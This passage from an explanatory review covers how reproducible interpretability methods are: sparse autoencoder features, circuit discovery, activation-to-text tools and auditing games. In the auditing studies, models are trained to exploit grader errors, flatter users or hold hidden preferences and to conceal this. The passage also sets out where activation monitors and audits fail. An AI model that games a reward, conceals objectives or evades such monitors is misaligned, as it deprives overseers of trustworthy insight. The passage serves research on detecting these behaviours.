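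Only 42% of the features were shared. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Chance matches are not a concern at this threshold, because the best match among 32,768 random directions in a model the size of Pythia 160M would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia. On average, about 35% of an autoencoder's features had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of recurring, eight comparisons would leave only about 1% unmatched (0.58<sup>8</sup>), so some features must recur in nearly every autoencoder and others in hardly any.

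The overlap fell as the number of features rose and grew with longer training. It was lower for TopK autoencoders, which keep only the *k* strongest features at each token, than for an older design that penalises the total strength of the features. Many unmatched features still made sense to a reader. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it would be active. A clear label therefore doesn't guarantee that a second run will find the same feature.

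Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that suitable design choices can achieve consistency, and report a score of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language-model activations. Their score is the average similarity of matched features, while Paulo and Belrose counted the share of features with a similarity above 0.7. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.80, so all features count as shared, or that a third of the pairs are identical and the rest fall just below 0.7, so only a third count. The two results may therefore conflict less than they seem.

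For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They took one as the reference and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each of its features. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them, but most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. The 75% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 42%, because the model and dictionary size differ and this test compared only decoder directions. The 95 comparisons also give each feature its own recurrence rate, with a margin of error of at most about ±10 percentage points.

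Gerasimov and colleagues compared switching off stable features, meaning those that recurred, with switching off four times as many unstable ones. They used more unstable features because these are active less often. Removing the stable features did much more damage to both the reconstruction of activations and the model's prediction of the next token. Unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

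They also found that the unstable features from different runs lie in much the same region of the activation space, even though the individual directions differ. Suppose one autoencoder has features along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has them along (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No feature in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so a tester who compared single features would find no matches. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so comparing the spaces would show perfect agreement.

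Pooling the features of several runs and keeping those that recur most often produced more stable autoencoders, partly because the features were selected for stability. These autoencoders still reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones. Such results remain difficult to compare across studies. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and found that differences in design, goals and experimental settings make it harder to draw conclusions about how well autoencoders work.

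### Circuits from resampled prompts

A circuit is a small set of internal connections that is supposed to account for one behaviour, such as completing a date range with a later year. To score a connection *e*, researchers run the model on a prompt *x*, then replace only the signal through *e* with the signal from an altered prompt *x*<sub>corr</sub>:

$$S(e)=Y\bigl(x,M_e(x_{\text{corr}})\bigr)-Y\bigl(x,M_e(x)\bigr)$$

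*M<sub>e</sub>* is the signal through the connection, and *Y* measures the output, for instance the probability of a correct year. The researchers average the scores over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest effects. Exact scores take too much computation for most models, so the researchers usually estimate them from gradients.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the result of this search varies by resampling the prompts 100 times with replacement and searching for a circuit each time. They did this on GPT-2 small and two versions of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.561 across models and tasks, so two circuits of 20 connections each would typically share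 about 14. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average is above 0.8, which corresponds to sharing about 18 of 20 connections.

Circuits varied less when the researchers generated new prompts (0.790) or paraphrased the old ones (0.799) than when they resampled the old ones. This is surprising because new prompts should normally cause at least as much variation as resampled ones. The averages are not fully comparable, because the paraphrasing experiment covered only two of the three tasks.

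The scores of individual connections also varied from prompt to prompt. For exact scores on GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often about half the mean, and for gradient estimates it often exceeded the mean. Méloux and colleagues regard this variation as the root cause of the instability, but it need not make the average unreliable. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of 10% of the mean. The cut-off is a larger problem, because connections with nearly equal scores can move in or out of the circuit when their averages change slightly.

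Changing the settings had an even greater effect than resampling. With the same data on the date task, one combination of settings produced a circuit of 10 connections for Llama and another produced one of 28. The circuits shared only three connections, yet their answers differed from the full model's at similar rates (20% and 19%).

If two such circuits both truly reproduce the behaviour, testing more prompts would not settle which is right. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations, so the usual criteria did not define a single explanation to measure. The same may not hold for every behaviour of a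 large model, and some of the variation in the later study may be ordinary sampling error.

### Translating activations into text

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describe an activation in ordinary sentences. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, turns the activation *h* into a text *z*. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the average error:

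$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\bigl\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\bigr\|^2$$

AR(*z*) is the reconstructed activation. According to Anthropic, nobody can directly check whether such a text is accurate, so training treats a text as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The finished tools recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

The two copies could in principle develop a private code that reconstructs activations well but misleads human readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the texts, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions were only slightly worse, so they seem to depend on the ordinary meaning of the texts.

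The texts nevertheless contain many false statements. When the researchers checked claims about the passage the model had been processing, general themes were right about 64% of the time and specific details, such as quotations, 24%, according to The Decoder. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, one text named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. These rates cover claims that a tester can check against the passage, so they do not apply directly to claims about what the model was planning or suspected, which auditors care about most.

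The verbalizer draws its words at random, so a second run on the same activation can produce different text. In a related check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the activations at the last ten tokens of a passage and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. Recurrence is weaker evidence than agreement between independent testers, because neighbouring activations contain similar information and the tool may make the same error on all of them.

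An alternative tool, the activation oracle, answers a tester's questions about an activation. In the same study, rewording the question shifted the oracles' accuracy by up to ten percentage points in either direction. Two testers who want the same information could therefore get different answers if they phrase the question differently.

The counting rule also affects the estimate. To estimate how often Opus 4.6 internally represented a situation as a test, the researchers translated 50 random tokens per conversation into text and flagged the conversation if any of the texts referred to a test. If each text had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, this rule would wrongly flag 5% of conversations, and almost 10% with 100 tokens. The researchers flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, or 4%, and more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations. But 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true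 rate from 0.5% to 14%, so a result just above 5% would mean little. The researchers recommend using the figures only to compare conditions.

The tool is more convincing when another method confirms its output. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the tool's texts suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker long before it replied. This led the researchers to look for, and find, faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated but the answer had not.

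### Searching for a planted objective

Testers can score an investigation of a language model if someone has trained the model to have a known objective. In 2025, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal this. The training documents included an invented research paper listing 52 biases of such grading systems, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Four teams that did not know the objective tried to find it. Three could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing answers and searches of the training data.

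The three teams with full access found the objective, and the fourth did not. The exercise resembles a reproducibility test more than most studies of language models do, because the teams worked separately and chose their own methods. But the teams' different levels of access make it hard to judge how much their skill mattered, and with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the 75% success rate is about 19% to 99%. The same people also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

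In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the search. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden preference for Russia's interests, in Llama 3.3 70B. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

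| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Varied raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Varied prompts with the start of the model's reply already written | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Shifting the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

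The three most successful tools do not need access to activations, and a second model wrote their varied inputs. Each row is based on 896 runs, so its margin of error is at most about 3 percentage points for new runs on the same models. The margin is much wider for other behaviours, because the sample includes only 14. If success rates had a standard deviation of 40 points between behaviours, the margin would be about ±21 points.

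Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. Sheshadri and colleagues highlight one case, a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, where sparse autoencoders raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Among hundreds of combinations of tool and model, a few differences this large could arise by chance. However, several other tools did even better on this model, succeeding in 14 or 15 runs out of 16.

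A useful tool did not always lead to a correct conclusion. On models trained to cheat on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Even if a tool gives the same evidence every time, audits that depend on interpreting that evidence can reach different conclusions.

The 16 runs measure the repeatability of one agent. Other investigators might make mostly different mistakes, so reproducibility could be better or worse. The scoring is also generous because nine of the ten guesses can be wrong without penalty. An auditor of a real model would not know which guess to believe. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own.

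Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their text-translation tool to an agent investigating the model from the 2025 exercise. The Decoder reports that, without access to the training data, the agent found the root cause in 12% of runs, while agents with only conversation or autoencoders almost never did. At that rate, 16 independent runs would have an 87% chance of at least one success, but the auditor would still have to recognise it among the failures. The result also depended on which layer the tool translated. At a later layer, the texts mentioned individual biases but not the grading system behind them.

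Anthropic used its text-translation tool in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, and Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. When misconduct is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. If one conversation in 1,000 involves misconduct, and a monitor catches every case but also flags 4% of harmless conversations, about 40 of every 41 conversations it flags will be harmless. Reviewers therefore need another way to confirm what the tool's texts suggest.
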